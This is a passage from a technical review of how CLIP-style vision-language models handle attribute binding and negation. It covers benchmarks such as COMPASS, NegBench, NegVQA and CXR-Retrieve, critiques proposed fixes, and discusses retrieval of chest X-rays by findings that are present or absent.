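T5's score of 23.6% and the perfect probe scores that Koishigarina and colleagues got come from text embeddings of the same CLIP model, but the tasks were very different. The probe trained on captions of one fixed form and only had to choose among eight colours. T5 trained on web captions and had to write every word of sometimes bizarre sentences, such as "a crab lifting a rhino". It could get the binding right and still fail because of one wrong noun, or it could replace an unlikely scene with a likelier one. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and suggest linear probes as a useful check. T5's low scores therefore don't show that binding is missing from the embeddings.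 The probe was tested with only three shapes and eight colours, so its perfect scores may not carry over to a sentence about a dentist and an ape.

### A proof about embeddings that add up their parts

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem lies in the geometry. They list conditions that an ideal space of embeddings should meet and try to prove that meeting the first one, representing which objects are present, rules out meeting those for binding, spatial relations or negation. The argument about binding goes as follows:

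1. Each image and each text gets one vector of length 1, and the match score is their cosine similarity.
2. The embedding of a picture with two objects should be as similar as possible to the embeddings of those two objects and as dissimilar as possible to those of all others. If the embeddings of all the objects roughly cancel out when added together, as random directions would, the best choice is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, rescaled to length 1.
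3. Giving an object a colour should change its embedding only a little, because a red car is still more like a black car than like a ball. The change points towards the text embedding of the colour. For objects that fit the colour equally well, it also has the same size.

Write $\mathbf{v}_{\text{car}}$ and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{ball}}$ for the image embeddings of the objects, and $\mathbf{u}_{\text{red}}$ and $\mathbf{u}_{\text{black}}$ for the text embeddings of the colours. By step 3, a red car is $(1-\delta)\mathbf{v}_{\text{car}}+p\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{red}}$ and a black ball is $(1-\delta)\mathbf{v}_{\text{ball}}+q\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{black}}$, where $\delta$ is small and $p$ and $q$ are the sizes of the two colour changes. Before rescaling, the picture that contains both is

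$$(1-\delta)(\mathbf{v}_{\text{car}}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{ball}})+p\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{red}}+q\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{black}}$$

A black car and a red ball give the same sum as a red car and a black ball, so the two pictures have the same embedding and no later processing could tell them apart. Kang and colleagues conclude that retraining CLIP, fine-tuning it or re-projecting its embeddings can't help, which would rule out the linear map as a fix.

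The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on step 2, which Kang and colleagues' conditions don't require. The conditions only require that a picture of a car and a ball be more similar to "car" than to, say, "tree". Many vectors near the sum would satisfy this. For example, we could add a small extra component to the embedding when the car is red and the ball black, and subtract it when the colours are swapped. If the component is small enough, all the required comparisons still hold, but the two pictures have different embeddings. Kang and colleagues say that their result survives random noise in the colour change, but this component isn't random noise because it consistently depends on which object has which colour.

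The experiments also contradict the stronger reading of the proof, because no probe could get 96% on CLEVR's images if swapped scenes had identical embeddings. Koishigarina and colleagues also fine-tuned all of CLIP on CLEVR and PUG:SPARE, still using one vector per image and the ordinary similarity, and it chose the right caption 100% of the time on both. CLIP's embeddings may still be mostly sums of their parts, with the binding as a small remainder. That would fit both the proof and the probes, and would help explain why the binding has so little influence on the match score.

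Their argument about negation has a similar form. They require "not a cat" to be less similar to "a cat" than any other text is, and derive that its embedding must be the exact opposite, $\mathbf{u}_{\text{not cat}}=-\mathbf{u}_{\text{cat}}$. They also require "not a cat" and "not a dog" to be more similar to each other than "a cat" and "a dog" are, because most things are neither. Both can't hold, since

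$$(-\mathbf{u}_{\text{cat}})\cdot(-\mathbf{u}_{\text{dog}})=\mathbf{u}_{\text{cat}}\cdot\mathbf{u}_{\text{dog}}$$

Here too, much depends on whether the requirements are reasonable. "A cat" and "not a cat" are both about cats, so it isn't obvious that they should be further apart than "a cat" and an unrelated phrase such as "a tax return".

### Longer captions and the integration gap

Tests with only two coloured objects per caption don't show how models handle longer descriptions. Kamath and colleagues split Winoground by caption length and averaged the scores of four dual encoders. The average Text Score was 47.2 for captions of up to five words, but 18.5 for captions of more than ten, which is below the chance score of 25. Longer captions contain more things to recognise and more relations between them, and either could cause the drop.

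Gandhi and colleagues designed COMPASS to separate the two. Take a caption with $N$ parts, each of which is an object, an attribute or a relation. For every part there is a wrong caption that changes only that part, so "a dark brown sofa in the living room" might become "a dark brown chair in the living room". In the composed version of the test, the full caption has to score higher than all $N$ wrong ones. In the decomposed version, the model makes $N$ separate choices between short captions, such as "There is a sofa in the image" and "There is a chair in the image", and passes only if it gets all of them right. The integration gap is

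$$\Delta=\text{decomposed accuracy}-\text{composed accuracy}$$

A positive gap means that a model does better on the separate parts than on the whole caption. The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over all caption lengths. PE-CLIP is a recent dual encoder, CE-CLIP is another model trained on hard negatives, and Qwen3 here is a large model that produces embeddings.

| | Objects and attributes | Objects and relations | All three |
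|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 2.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| PE-CLIP | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| NegCLIP | −2.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| CE-CLIP | −20.3 | −5.0 | −5.7 |
| BLIP-L | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 | 11.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

Most gaps are positive but small compared with the total failure rate. On captions with twelve objects and attributes, SigLIP 2 passed 7.9% of the composed cases and 19.2% of the decomposed ones, which don't require it to combine anything. By this measure, the need for joint reasoning accounts for only about 11 of the 92 percentage points it lost.

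SigLIP 2 may still be good at recognising individual parts despite this low score. If the choices are independent, passing 19.2% of cases with twelve choices requires getting about 87% of the choices right. Its score of 65.7% on two-part captions corresponds to about 81% per choice. The decomposed score falls with caption length because there are more choices to get wrong, not because each part becomes harder.

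Another weakness of the gap is that its two halves have different chance levels. Random guessing passes a composed case with probability $1/(N+1)$ and a decomposed one with probability $1/2^N$, which for twelve parts are 7.7% and 0.02%. A model that guessed would therefore have a negative gap, so the positive gaps in the table probably understate the difficulty of combining parts. SigLIP 2 scored 7.9% on the composed version, barely above chance, and 19.2% on the decomposed version, far above it. On twelve-part captions with objects and relations, five of the seven models scored below chance on the composed version.

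Chance doesn't explain CE-CLIP's negative gap, since the model passed 26.6% of the composed twelve-part cases with objects and attributes. Gandhi and colleagues think this suggests that compositional training can improve joint reasoning. But CE-CLIP learned from edited captions, and COMPASS makes its wrong captions by editing the right ones, so CE-CLIP may partly be detecting the edits, as DAC-LLM and SVLC seemed to do on hard positives.

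In a second analysis, Gandhi and colleagues gave each caption four wrong versions that all changed the same type of part, which kept chance accuracy at 20%. They then estimated how accuracy changed with the number of objects, attributes and relations in the caption. In captions with all three, each extra attribute lowered accuracy on attributes by 2.6 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, and each extra object lowered accuracy on objects by 1.8 to 3.6 points. Extra parts of a different type mostly had little effect or raised accuracy slightly. In captions without relations, however, extra attributes clearly lowered accuracy on objects for four of the seven models.

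They suggest that models may struggle to keep several items of the same type apart. The test's design offers a simpler explanation for some of this. When a caption has one attribute, all four wrong captions change that attribute, so the model only has to check one fact. When a caption has four attributes, each wrong caption can change a different one, so the model has to get all four right.

### Changing only how the model compares image and text

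If the encoders already capture the parts well, a different way of comparing image and text might be enough. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, tested this on groups of two CLEVR images and two captions, scored with Winoground's Group Score. The captions in each group swap colours, sizes, materials or quantities between objects. The new method leaves the encoders unchanged:

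1. Cut the image into many overlapping crops of different sizes.
2. Split the caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the full caption as an extra piece.
3. Compute an embedding for every crop and every piece of text, and find the most similar crop for each piece.
4. Average these best similarities to get the match score.

| | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
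| CLIP, ordinary similarity | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| CLIP, crops and phrases | 76.5 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| SigLIP 2 giant, ordinary similarity | 6.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| SigLIP 2 giant, crops and phrases | 96.2 | 18.1 | 91.7 | 19.7 |
| Chance | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The gain on colour is very large, but it doesn't show whether the whole-image embedding contains the binding. A crop around a red cube contains little else, so matching it to "red cube" only requires recognising one coloured object. The method does the binding outside the model, by splitting the scene and the sentence into parts. This may also be why size and quantity remain difficult. Enlarging a crop to the model's input size hides how big the object was, and a crop around one object doesn't show how many others there are.

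Miranda and colleagues trained a small transformer to match images with captions. It receives CLIP's separate vectors for image patches and text tokens and learns from ordinary COCO photos and captions. On the CLEVR groups, it raised CLIP's Group Score from 1.4 to 15.1. Full fine-tuning on the same photos left the score at 1.4, and NegCLIP scored 1.8. The same transformer scored only 1.2 when it received one vector per image and one per caption, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

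Although 15.1 is a large improvement, it is still slightly below chance. With this method, PE, the same encoder as Gandhi and colleagues' PE-CLIP, rose from 8.5 to 30.0, clearly above chance. So the patch and token vectors contain useful information about binding, but a model that learns to use it from everyday photos only partly succeeds on artificial scenes.

### Which repairs have worked

A better text encoder helps to some extent, as expected if the text encoder is the bottleneck. Kamath and colleagues tested a CLIP whose text encoder was first trained on ordinary text. It allowed perfect reconstruction of 28.9% of captions, compared with 13.2% for the standard CLIP of the same size. Its Text Score on captions that differ in a verb was 78, compared with 68 for standard CLIP. On captions with "before" and "after", it also allowed better reconstruction, but its Text Score was lower than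 standard CLIP's.

Koishigarina and colleagues' account predicts that aligning the existing embeddings is enough. This is clearly true for colours and objects that appeared together in training, but it fails for new pairs and doesn't carry over to other kinds of meaning. On What'sUp, which tests spatial relations between objects, the map trained on COCO scored 31%, the same as CLIP. A map trained on half of What'sUp's own examples reached 54% on the other half. Miranda and colleagues' failed attempt with one vector per image doesn't refute the account, because they trained their transformer on COCO and used CLEVR only for testing, while the successful map was trained on CLEVR scenes.

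Kang and colleagues predict that the problem can be fixed only by giving up the single vector. Their method computes the similarity between every text token and every image patch, and a small neural network turns this grid of similarities into a score. For words such as "left of", which have no visible counterpart, they replace the row of similarities with a fixed random pattern that the network can learn to recognise. After training on about 20,000 COCO examples, the method raised CLIP's score on What'sUp from 30.5 to 63.7. The score rose from 20.2 to 39.9 on a CLEVR binding test, where chance is 25, and from 61.8 to 68.1 on ARO's attribution test, where NegCLIP scores 72.4. On SugarCrepe's swapped objects, it rose only from 60.2 to 63.8, even with a language model simplifying the captions first.

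Repairs that keep the separate vectors have so far transferred best to unfamiliar scenes, but they lose much of the convenience of dual encoders. CLIP can store one vector per photo and compare a new query with millions of them almost instantly. The method of Kang and colleagues needs all the patch vectors of each photo, and the transformer of Miranda and colleagues has to process every photo together with every query. The linear map works with the stored vectors as they are, so it is the repair that needs the least storage and computation for a search system whose users mostly ask for combinations covered in training.

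## NegBench: testing the words "no" and "not"

Negation is harder than swapped colours for a model that matches words to pictures. When two colours change places in a caption, every word still refers to something in the picture, but "no dog" mentions something that the right picture doesn't contain. If someone searches for "a park with no dog", such a model will tend to rank parks with dogs first.

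*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark that tests whether models understand words such as "no" and "not". It has 79,239 test items based on photos (from the COCO and VOC2007 collections), videos, chest X-rays and computer-generated images. Most questions count twice, once in a fixed sentence pattern and once in a paraphrase by the language model LLaMA 3.1.

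### The two tasks

For each photo, Alhamoud and colleagues chose an absent object that often appears alongside the objects people had labelled in it, such as a fork missing from a kitchen scene. In the retrieval task, they added to the photo's ordinary caption that this object was absent, and the model had to rank that photo among its top five results (Recall@5).

In the other task, the model chooses between four descriptions of one image, so chance is 25%. The descriptions come in three types:

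- affirmative, such as "This image includes a dog"
- negation only, such as "This image does not include a cat"
- hybrid, such as "This image includes a dog but not a cat"

Ordinary photos rarely come in pairs that differ in just one object, so Alhamoud and colleagues also made a synthetic set, HardNeg-Syn. They used LLaMA to propose scenes with two related objects, such as an armadillo next to a cactus. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce each scene twice, once with both objects and once without the second, and checked the results with an object detector.

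On COCO, the added denial lowered CLIP's Recall@5 from 54.8 to 48.0. The losses were larger on HardNeg-Syn, where NegCLIP lost 23.0 points and ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained specifically on negation, lost 18.0.

The best score on the four-way questions was CLIP's 39% on COCO. An appendix table gives CLIP only 16% on COCO without explaining the difference, but two later papers, *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) and *HANCLIP* (2026), also report 39%. Larger image encoders didn't help, across a range from 86 million to 632 million parameters, and SigLIP did no better. *Negation Through Affirmation* also found no improvement with newer encoders, as the large version of SigLIP 2 scored 25.1%.

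Accuracy varied widely by question type, which the overall score doesn't show. On VOC2007, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the right answer was affirmative, but 3% when it contained only a negation.

### Why CLIP picks "does not include a dog"

A score of 3% is far below chance, so something must draw CLIP to the wrong answers. Take a photo of a dog on a sofa, with no cat, and a model that ignores the word "not". The similarities are invented:

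| Description | What the model reacts to | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| This image does not include a cat (correct) | cat | 0.18 |
| This image does not include a dog | dog | 0.30 |
| This image includes a cat | cat | 0.18 |
| This image includes a cat but not a dog | cat, dog | 0.25 |

The model picks "does not include a dog" because that sentence mentions only the dog. The correct answer mentions only the missing animal, so the model would score 0% on questions like this one.

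The same model does well when the correct answer is "This image includes a dog", because that sentence names what is in the photo. CLIP's 82% on affirmative questions is therefore weak evidence that it can tell an affirmation from a denial.

Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency affirmation bias, a name that can mislead. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tendency to select positive captions, but on NegBench most CLIP models chose negated sentences too often. The models favour sentences that mention an object in the photo, even if the sentence says the object is absent. About two thirds of the questions offer no correct affirmative sentence, so the description that best matches the objects in the photo is often one that wrongly says an object is absent.

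### ConCLIP and the embedding plots

*Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024) introduced ConCLIP and the benchmark CC-Neg. Each CC-Neg item has an image, a true caption and a caption negating something the image shows. After training on such captions, ConCLIP scored over 99% on the test captions with "not" and "without". But the negated caption is always wrong, as in CREPE's negation test, so a model could score as well by rejecting every negated caption.

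These scores didn't carry over to NegBench, where ConCLIP got 24.4% on COCO, about the same as guessing. It got only 15.6% of the questions with affirmative answers right. A habit of rejecting negated captions would help on those questions, so it can't explain the result. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports more generally that models trained to handle denials of objects that are present can do worse than plain CLIP on denials of objects that are absent, and vice versa.

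Alhamoud and colleagues examined how the text encoders represent negation by writing 24 affirmative and 24 negated sentences for each of several objects. They plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The affirmative and negated sentences about an object overlapped for CLIP and NegCLIP. ConCLIP separated them, but it put all the negated sentences in nearly the same place, so "no dog" and "no car" were almost indistinguishable. Sentence Transformer, a text-only model, separated the sentences both by object and by negation.

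The overlap in CLIP's plot doesn't prove that its text encoder loses the word "not", because a two-dimensional plot leaves out any direction with little variation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) used a language model to negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's internal text representations to tell the originals from the negated versions. At the text encoder's fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate.

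This resembles the probe results for colours, but it is much weaker evidence. The classifier only has to detect whether a caption contains a negation, which it could do from an unordered list of the caption's words. It doesn't have to identify which object is negated.

### What the retrieval scores miss

Sammani and colleagues also object to how NegBench scores retrieval. Many COCO photos show a clean kitchen with nobody in it, but NegBench counts only one as correct for a caption describing that scene. They therefore had a generative model, Qwen3-VL, judge whether each retrieved image fits the rest of the query and whether it contains the object the query says is absent.

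With the 8B version of the judge, CLIP's top image fitted the rest of the query 46.7% of the time, and it both fitted and lacked the denied object 39.4% of the time. So when CLIP found a fitting scene, the denied object was absent in about 84% of cases. For NegCLIP the figures were 60.9% and 51.7%, or about 85%. NegCLIP therefore finds a fitting scene more often, but the images it finds are hardly more likely to lack the denied object. The 84% doesn't show that CLIP understands "no", because most photos of a given scene lack any particular object anyway.

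Pokhrel and colleagues deleted the denial from each COCO query and searched with the rest. CLIP's Recall@5 rose from 47.9 to 53.6, close to the 54.8 it gets with the original captions. A system can therefore recover most of the loss without checking whether the denied object is present, which makes the four-way questions and HardNeg-Syn better tests of negation.

### Two medical models on chest X-rays

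The medical part of NegBench uses CheXpert, a collection of labelled chest X-rays. Alhamoud and colleagues compared two tasks, each with two options. The control task offers two different findings, such as "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis". A lung opacity is an area that looks whiter than normal lung, and atelectasis is the collapse of part of a lung. The negation task offers "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity".

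BiomedCLIP scored 15.8 points lower on the negation task than on the control task, and another medical dual encoder, CONCH, scored 33.2 points lower. We would expect a drop from a model that ignores "not", because both options in the negation task name the same finding and it could do no better than chance.

CONCH's larger drop is weak evidence about radiology, however, because its developers built it for computational pathology and trained it on microscope images of tissue, not chest X-rays. A model that can't recognise a lung opacity would fail the negation task even if it handled "not" correctly. BiomedCLIP is a fairer choice because it learned from many kinds of scientific figures, but it isn't a specialised chest X-ray model either.

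The control task has a weakness too. In the published examples, lung opacity is the right answer in both tasks. If that holds for most questions, a model could do well on the control just because it scores the words "Lung Opacity" higher than other findings for any X-ray. Part of the drop would then come from losing this advantage.

### Fine-tuning on synthetic negated captions

One likely cause of the problem is a shortage of negated captions in the training data. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions used for pretraining contain a negation. Alhamoud and colleagues therefore made millions of negated captions from CC12M, a web dataset of about 10 million image-text pairs:

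1. LLaMA listed the objects that a caption mentions, along with others that would fit the scene but don't appear in it.
2. An object detector checked that the first group was in the image and the second was not.
3. LLaMA wrote three new captions per image that mention the absent objects naturally, about 30 million in all.
4. For a second dataset, each image got one correct description and three wrong ones, about 40 million in all.

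They used the ordinary contrastive loss for the new captions. For the sets of four descriptions, they added a loss that makes the correct description compete directly with the three wrong ones. If $s_j$ is the similarity between the image and description $j$, and $c$ is the correct description, the loss for one image is

$$-\log\frac{e^{t s_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{t s_j}}$$

A model that ignores "not" can't make this loss small, because some wrong descriptions name the objects in the image. These are the results on COCO:

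| Model and extra training | Recall@5, original captions | Recall@5, negated captions | Four-way questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP, ordinary CC12M captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| CLIP, negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| CLIP, negated captions and four-way sets | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| NegCLIP | 68.7 | 64.4 | 28.6 |
| NegCLIP, ordinary CC12M captions | 70.2 | 66.0 | 28.9 |
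| NegCLIP, negated captions | 68.6 | 67.5 | 40.4 |
| NegCLIP, negated captions and four-way sets | 69.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

The paper reports a gain on four-way questions of 28% in its abstract and 40% in its introduction. The lower figure matches the table, where NegCLIP gained 27.6 percentage points from a score barely above chance and CLIP gained 15.2. The claimed 10% gain in retrieval matches CLIP's rise from 48.0 to 57.8, but training on ordinary CC12M captions alone raised the score to 54.5, so the negated captions account for only about a third of that gain.

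The training sets of four descriptions also closely resemble the test questions, and LLaMA helped write both. Pokhrel and colleagues report that the fine-tuned CLIP still got only 33.2% of COCO's negation-only questions right.

Kim and Lee argue that the problem comes from the way models compare images with text as well as from scarce data. The table gives this some support, because adding the four-way sets and their loss raised CLIP's score on the questions by another 7 points, but it also lowered CLIP's retrieval performance.

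### Repairs that leave CLIP unchanged

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 keep CLIP's encoders fixed and change how they handle a negated sentence. SpaceVLM represents a negated concept as a region of the embedding space instead of a single point. PeakPatch corrects the match score with a small network that reads CLIP's intermediate layers. Pokhrel and colleagues propose NAES, which works as follows:

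1. A small text model finds the denied part of the description and labels the sentence affirmative, hybrid or negation only.
2. For an affirmative or hybrid sentence, CLIP matches the affirmed part to the image. Hybrid sentences also get a small correction for evidence that the denied object is present.
3. For a negation-only sentence, the method measures the evidence $e$ that the denied object is present and gives the sentence the score $2c-e$, where $c$ is a fixed reference value.

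If $c$ is 0.25 and the photo of the dog gives evidence of 0.31 for a dog and 0.17 for a cat, "no dog" scores 0.19 and "no cat" scores 0.33, so the correct denial gets the higher score. A second version of NAES replaces the fixed reference with one computed from the other answer options.

The table gives the percentages correct on COCO that Pokhrel and colleagues collected for each type of right answer. All rows use the same size of OpenAI's CLIP.

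| | Affirmative | Hybrid | Negation only | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.1 | 39.3 | 6.8 | 39.3 |
| NegCLIP | 49.2 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 26.8 |
| ConCLIP | 15.6 | 25.3 | 32.9 | 24.4 |
| Patch-and-token method of Kang and colleagues | 71.2 | 68.0 | 6.6 | 48.6 |
| SpaceVLM | 77.4 | 50.0 | 71.8 | 66.3 |
| PeakPatch | 98.1 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 74.3 |
| NAES, fixed reference | 76.8 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
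| NAES, reference from the options | 76.6 | 75.5 | 84.5 | 78.7 |

Kang and colleagues' method improved colour binding by comparing image patches with words, but it scores only 6.6% on negation-only questions. Keeping more detail from the image doesn't help if the model still gives a sentence a higher score for mentioning an object in the image, even when the sentence says the object is absent.

Some of the 84.5% doesn't depend on the image. When Pokhrel and colleagues gave NAES no image, it got 50.0% of the negation-only questions right and almost none of the others, as it would if it always picked a pure denial and guessed which one. NAES does use the image, since it scores much higher than 50% with the real one, but 50% is a fairer baseline for these questions than 25%.

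NAES's accuracy also depends on the wrong options. Replacing one with a hybrid sentence that affirmed one object in the photo and denied another that was also there lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 60.0%. Such a sentence is false, but its affirmed part matches the image well, and the correction for the denied object was often too weak to outweigh that match.

All of this concerns missing objects, but denials can also be about properties, actions or relations, as in "a skier not looking at the camera". On 440 expressions that included these types, a variant of the method scored between 60.7% and 64.1%, compared with 58.0% for CLIP, and the gains were small enough to be due to chance. The repairs may not carry over well to other languages either. Moraitaki and colleagues tested SpaceVLM in seven languages and found large improvements in English, Greek, Spanish and Tagalog but more varied results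 in the other three.

### Generative models

LLaVA did much better than the CLIP models on NegBench's four-way questions, although it uses a CLIP image encoder. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that its language model was trained on far more negated sentences than CLIP's text encoder was. But generative models also make mistakes with negation, especially in questions.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions from existing tests, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?". Each question has two options, and negating the question makes the originally wrong option correct. Across 20 models, accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 percentage points. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

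A model that ignores "not" gets a negated question wrong whenever it knows the answer to the original. If it answers a share $a$ of the original questions correctly and ignores "not" in a share $p$ of the negated ones, its expected accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,a+p\,(1-a)$$

For Qwen2-VL-72B, $a$ is 0.922, and an accuracy of 0.727 implies that $p$ is about 0.23. By this rough estimate, the model ignored "not" in nearly a quarter of the questions.

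The formula also helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found that, in some model families, accuracy on negated questions first fell as models got larger and then rose. Suppose a small model has $a=0.55$ and $p=0.9$, which gives 46%. A medium-sized model with $a=0.80$ and $p=0.8$ gets 32%, because it picks out more of the answers that it should reject. Accuracy recovers only once $p$ falls far enough.

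Newer models have improved for their size. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports NegVQA scores of 73.2% for LLaVA-OneVision2-8B and 70.6% for Qwen3VL-8B, about the same as the previous year's 72B model. Adding a short description of the question's form and a one-sentence strategy for answering it raised these scores to 76.3% and 75.5%. A simpler instruction, to answer the question without the negation and then choose the other option, lowered Qwen3VL-2B's score from 51.0% to 29.8%. The model may have followed only the first half of the instruction.

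They also wrote 1,000 questions that express negation without "no", "not" or "without". Qwen3VL-8B scored only 50.5% on these with an ordinary prompt. Radiologists often report that a finding is absent this way too, for example by writing that the lungs are clear.

The most recent models in these tests still often give the same answer after a question is negated. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models open questions with and without negation, and looked only at cases where the original answer was correct. On two sets of questions about images, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer after negation in 39% and 43% of these cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 26% and 31%. The open models tested repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of these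 models and found that negation works partly by suppressing the original answer, and that this suppression can be too weak when the model strongly favours that answer.

People rarely ask open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might reasonably read the "not" as a mistake. The repetition rates may therefore overstate how often these models misread negation in ordinary use. Models that misread "not" may still be able to tell when something is missing from an image. Sammani and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL as their judge because such models are good at simple questions like "Is there a cashier in the image?", which test for absence without using a negation.

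## Searching chest X-rays by findings present and absent

NegBench's X-ray questions gave a model one image and two statements. A researcher searching a hospital archive instead types a short request, such as "pleural effusion and no pneumothorax", and wants the matching images out of thousands. In *CXR-Retrieve*, Erez, Kimhi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such searches from MIMIC-CXR's official test images.

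### From a query to a set of conditions

The benchmark has 5,159 X-rays and 145 queries about ten findings. Ten queries name a single finding, 45 ask for two findings together, and 90 ask for one finding without another. An image counts as correct only if it meets every condition in the query, so for the query above it must show an effusion and no pneumothorax.

The benchmark uses MIMIC-CXR's labels, which software extracts from the reports. Across the whole collection, 12.0% of the labels are affirmed, 4.7% are denied, 2.1% are uncertain, and 81.1% are blank, which means the report doesn't mention the finding.

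Because so many labels are blank, the definition of "no pneumothorax" matters a great deal. In the main scoring, Erez and colleagues accept any image whose report doesn't affirm a pneumothorax, which is how researchers often select patients from old reports. This includes images whose reports never mention a pneumothorax or call one possible. Only about one in nineteen of the labels that satisfy a "no" is an actual denial.

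A blank doesn't always mean that a finding is absent, because a report may leave it out for other reasons. For example, a radiologist asked whether a feeding tube is in the right place may describe the tube and little else. Erez and colleagues therefore also give scores for a strict version, in which the report has to state that the unwanted finding is absent.

### What the encoders retrieved

They tested CLIP, BiomedCLIP, CXR-CLIP and their own fine-tuned version of CXR-CLIP. CXR-CLIP is a dual encoder that learned to match MIMIC-CXR's X-rays with their reports. The first three columns of the table give Precision@5, the percentage of the top five images that meet all the search conditions. The last column gives the percentage of the top five images in "A and no B" searches that have both A and B.

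| | A | A and B | A and no B | Both findings, despite "no B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.0 | 2.7 | 15.1 | 2.2 |
| BiomedCLIP | 22.0 | 5.3 | 16.2 | 4.9 |
| CXR-CLIP | 50.0 | 11.1 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| CXR-CLIP, fine-tuned | 48.0 | 19.6 | 42.0 | 1.6 |

Queries for two findings are hard partly because few images match them. Half of the 45 pairs have fewer than 50 matching images among the 5,159.

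Erez and colleagues attribute the poor results on "A and no B" to affirmation bias, the models' tendency to respond to the name of the unwanted finding. Their results support this explanation better for CLIP and BiomedCLIP than for CXR-CLIP. A model that ignored "no" should return images with both findings about equally often for "A and no B" and "A and B". CLIP does so (2.2% and 2.7%), as does BiomedCLIP (4.9% and 5.3%). For CXR-CLIP, the share drops from 11.1% for "A and B" to 2.7% for "A and no B", so the word "no" clearly affects what it retrieves.

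CXR-CLIP's main problem is that it also retrieves too few images with A. The last two columns add up to the share of retrieved images that have A, regardless of B. For CXR-CLIP this is 22.7%, less than half its share when the query names only A. One possible reason is that many denials in its training reports describe healthy chests, so "no" may make the search favour normal X-rays. CXR-CLIP may also be retrieving images that show only B, which the last column doesn't count.

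The fine-tuned model's 42.0% is a big improvement, but a system that ignored the word "no" could get a similar score. Suppose it deleted "and no B" from each query and used CXR-CLIP to search for A. On average, half of its top five images would show A. If a fifth of those also showed B (an assumed figure), the system would score 40%.

Under strict scoring, CXR-CLIP's Precision@5 falls from 20.0 to 5.3 and the fine-tuned model's from 42.0 to 8.6. For roughly four in five of the fine-tuned model's images counted as correct without strict scoring, the report never ruled out the unwanted finding. Someone collecting X-rays of patients without a pneumothorax would still have to check those images.

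### Training on findings instead of whole reports

To fine-tune CXR-CLIP, Erez and colleagues wrote short captions like the benchmark's queries. Half name one finding, a quarter name two, and a quarter affirm one finding and deny another. For each caption $i$ and finding $l$, they set $y_{il}$ to 1 if the caption affirms the finding, −1 if it denies it and 0 if it doesn't mention it. The agreement between two captions is

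$$K_{ij}=\sum_l y_{il}\,y_{jl}$$

The training pulls an image towards another image's caption when $K$ is positive and pushes them apart when $K$ is negative. The captions "edema and no consolidation" and "consolidation" have $K=-1$, so they count as contradictory. (Edema is fluid in the lung tissue.) Findings that a caption doesn't mention have to be 0, because if they counted as absent, an X-ray with edema would contradict nearly every X-ray whose report doesn't mention edema.

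This scheme has a gap. "Edema and no consolidation" and "edema and consolidation" agree on one finding and disagree on the other, so $K$ is 0. Training therefore treats them like any unrelated pair, although confusing them is the mistake counted in the last column of the table.

Erez and colleagues also tested which parts of the training helped. Fine-tuning on the same captions with the ordinary contrastive loss raised Precision@5 on "A and no B" from 20.0 to 35.5, and the two additions raised it to 37.1 and then 42.0. Training only on captions with a single finding and no denials gave 34.0. Well over half of the gain therefore seems to come from learning to handle short search phrases.

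Precision@5 on single-finding queries dropped slightly, from 50.0 to 48.0, or one fewer relevant image in every fifty retrieved. The fine-tuned model kept most of its lead over CXR-CLIP when the queries were worded "an image with A but without B". It scored 41.6 on these, but CXR-CLIP also improved, to 25.8, so the lead shrank from 22 points to 16.

### Comparing a positive and a negative prompt

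Diagnosing a disease without training on labelled examples of it, known as zero-shot diagnosis, raises the same problem. Tiu and colleagues computed CheXzero's probability of consolidation from an X-ray's similarities $s_+$ and $s_-$ to the prompts "consolidation" and "no consolidation":

$$P=\frac{e^{ts_+}}{e^{ts_+}+e^{ts_-}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t(s_+-s_-)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two similarities. If the text encoder gave both prompts the same embedding, every X-ray would get a probability of 50%.

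Tiu and colleagues measured performance with AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with a finding scores higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. CheXzero averaged 0.889 on five findings in 500 X-rays from a different hospital, and its yes-or-no predictions were on average about as good as those of three radiologists.

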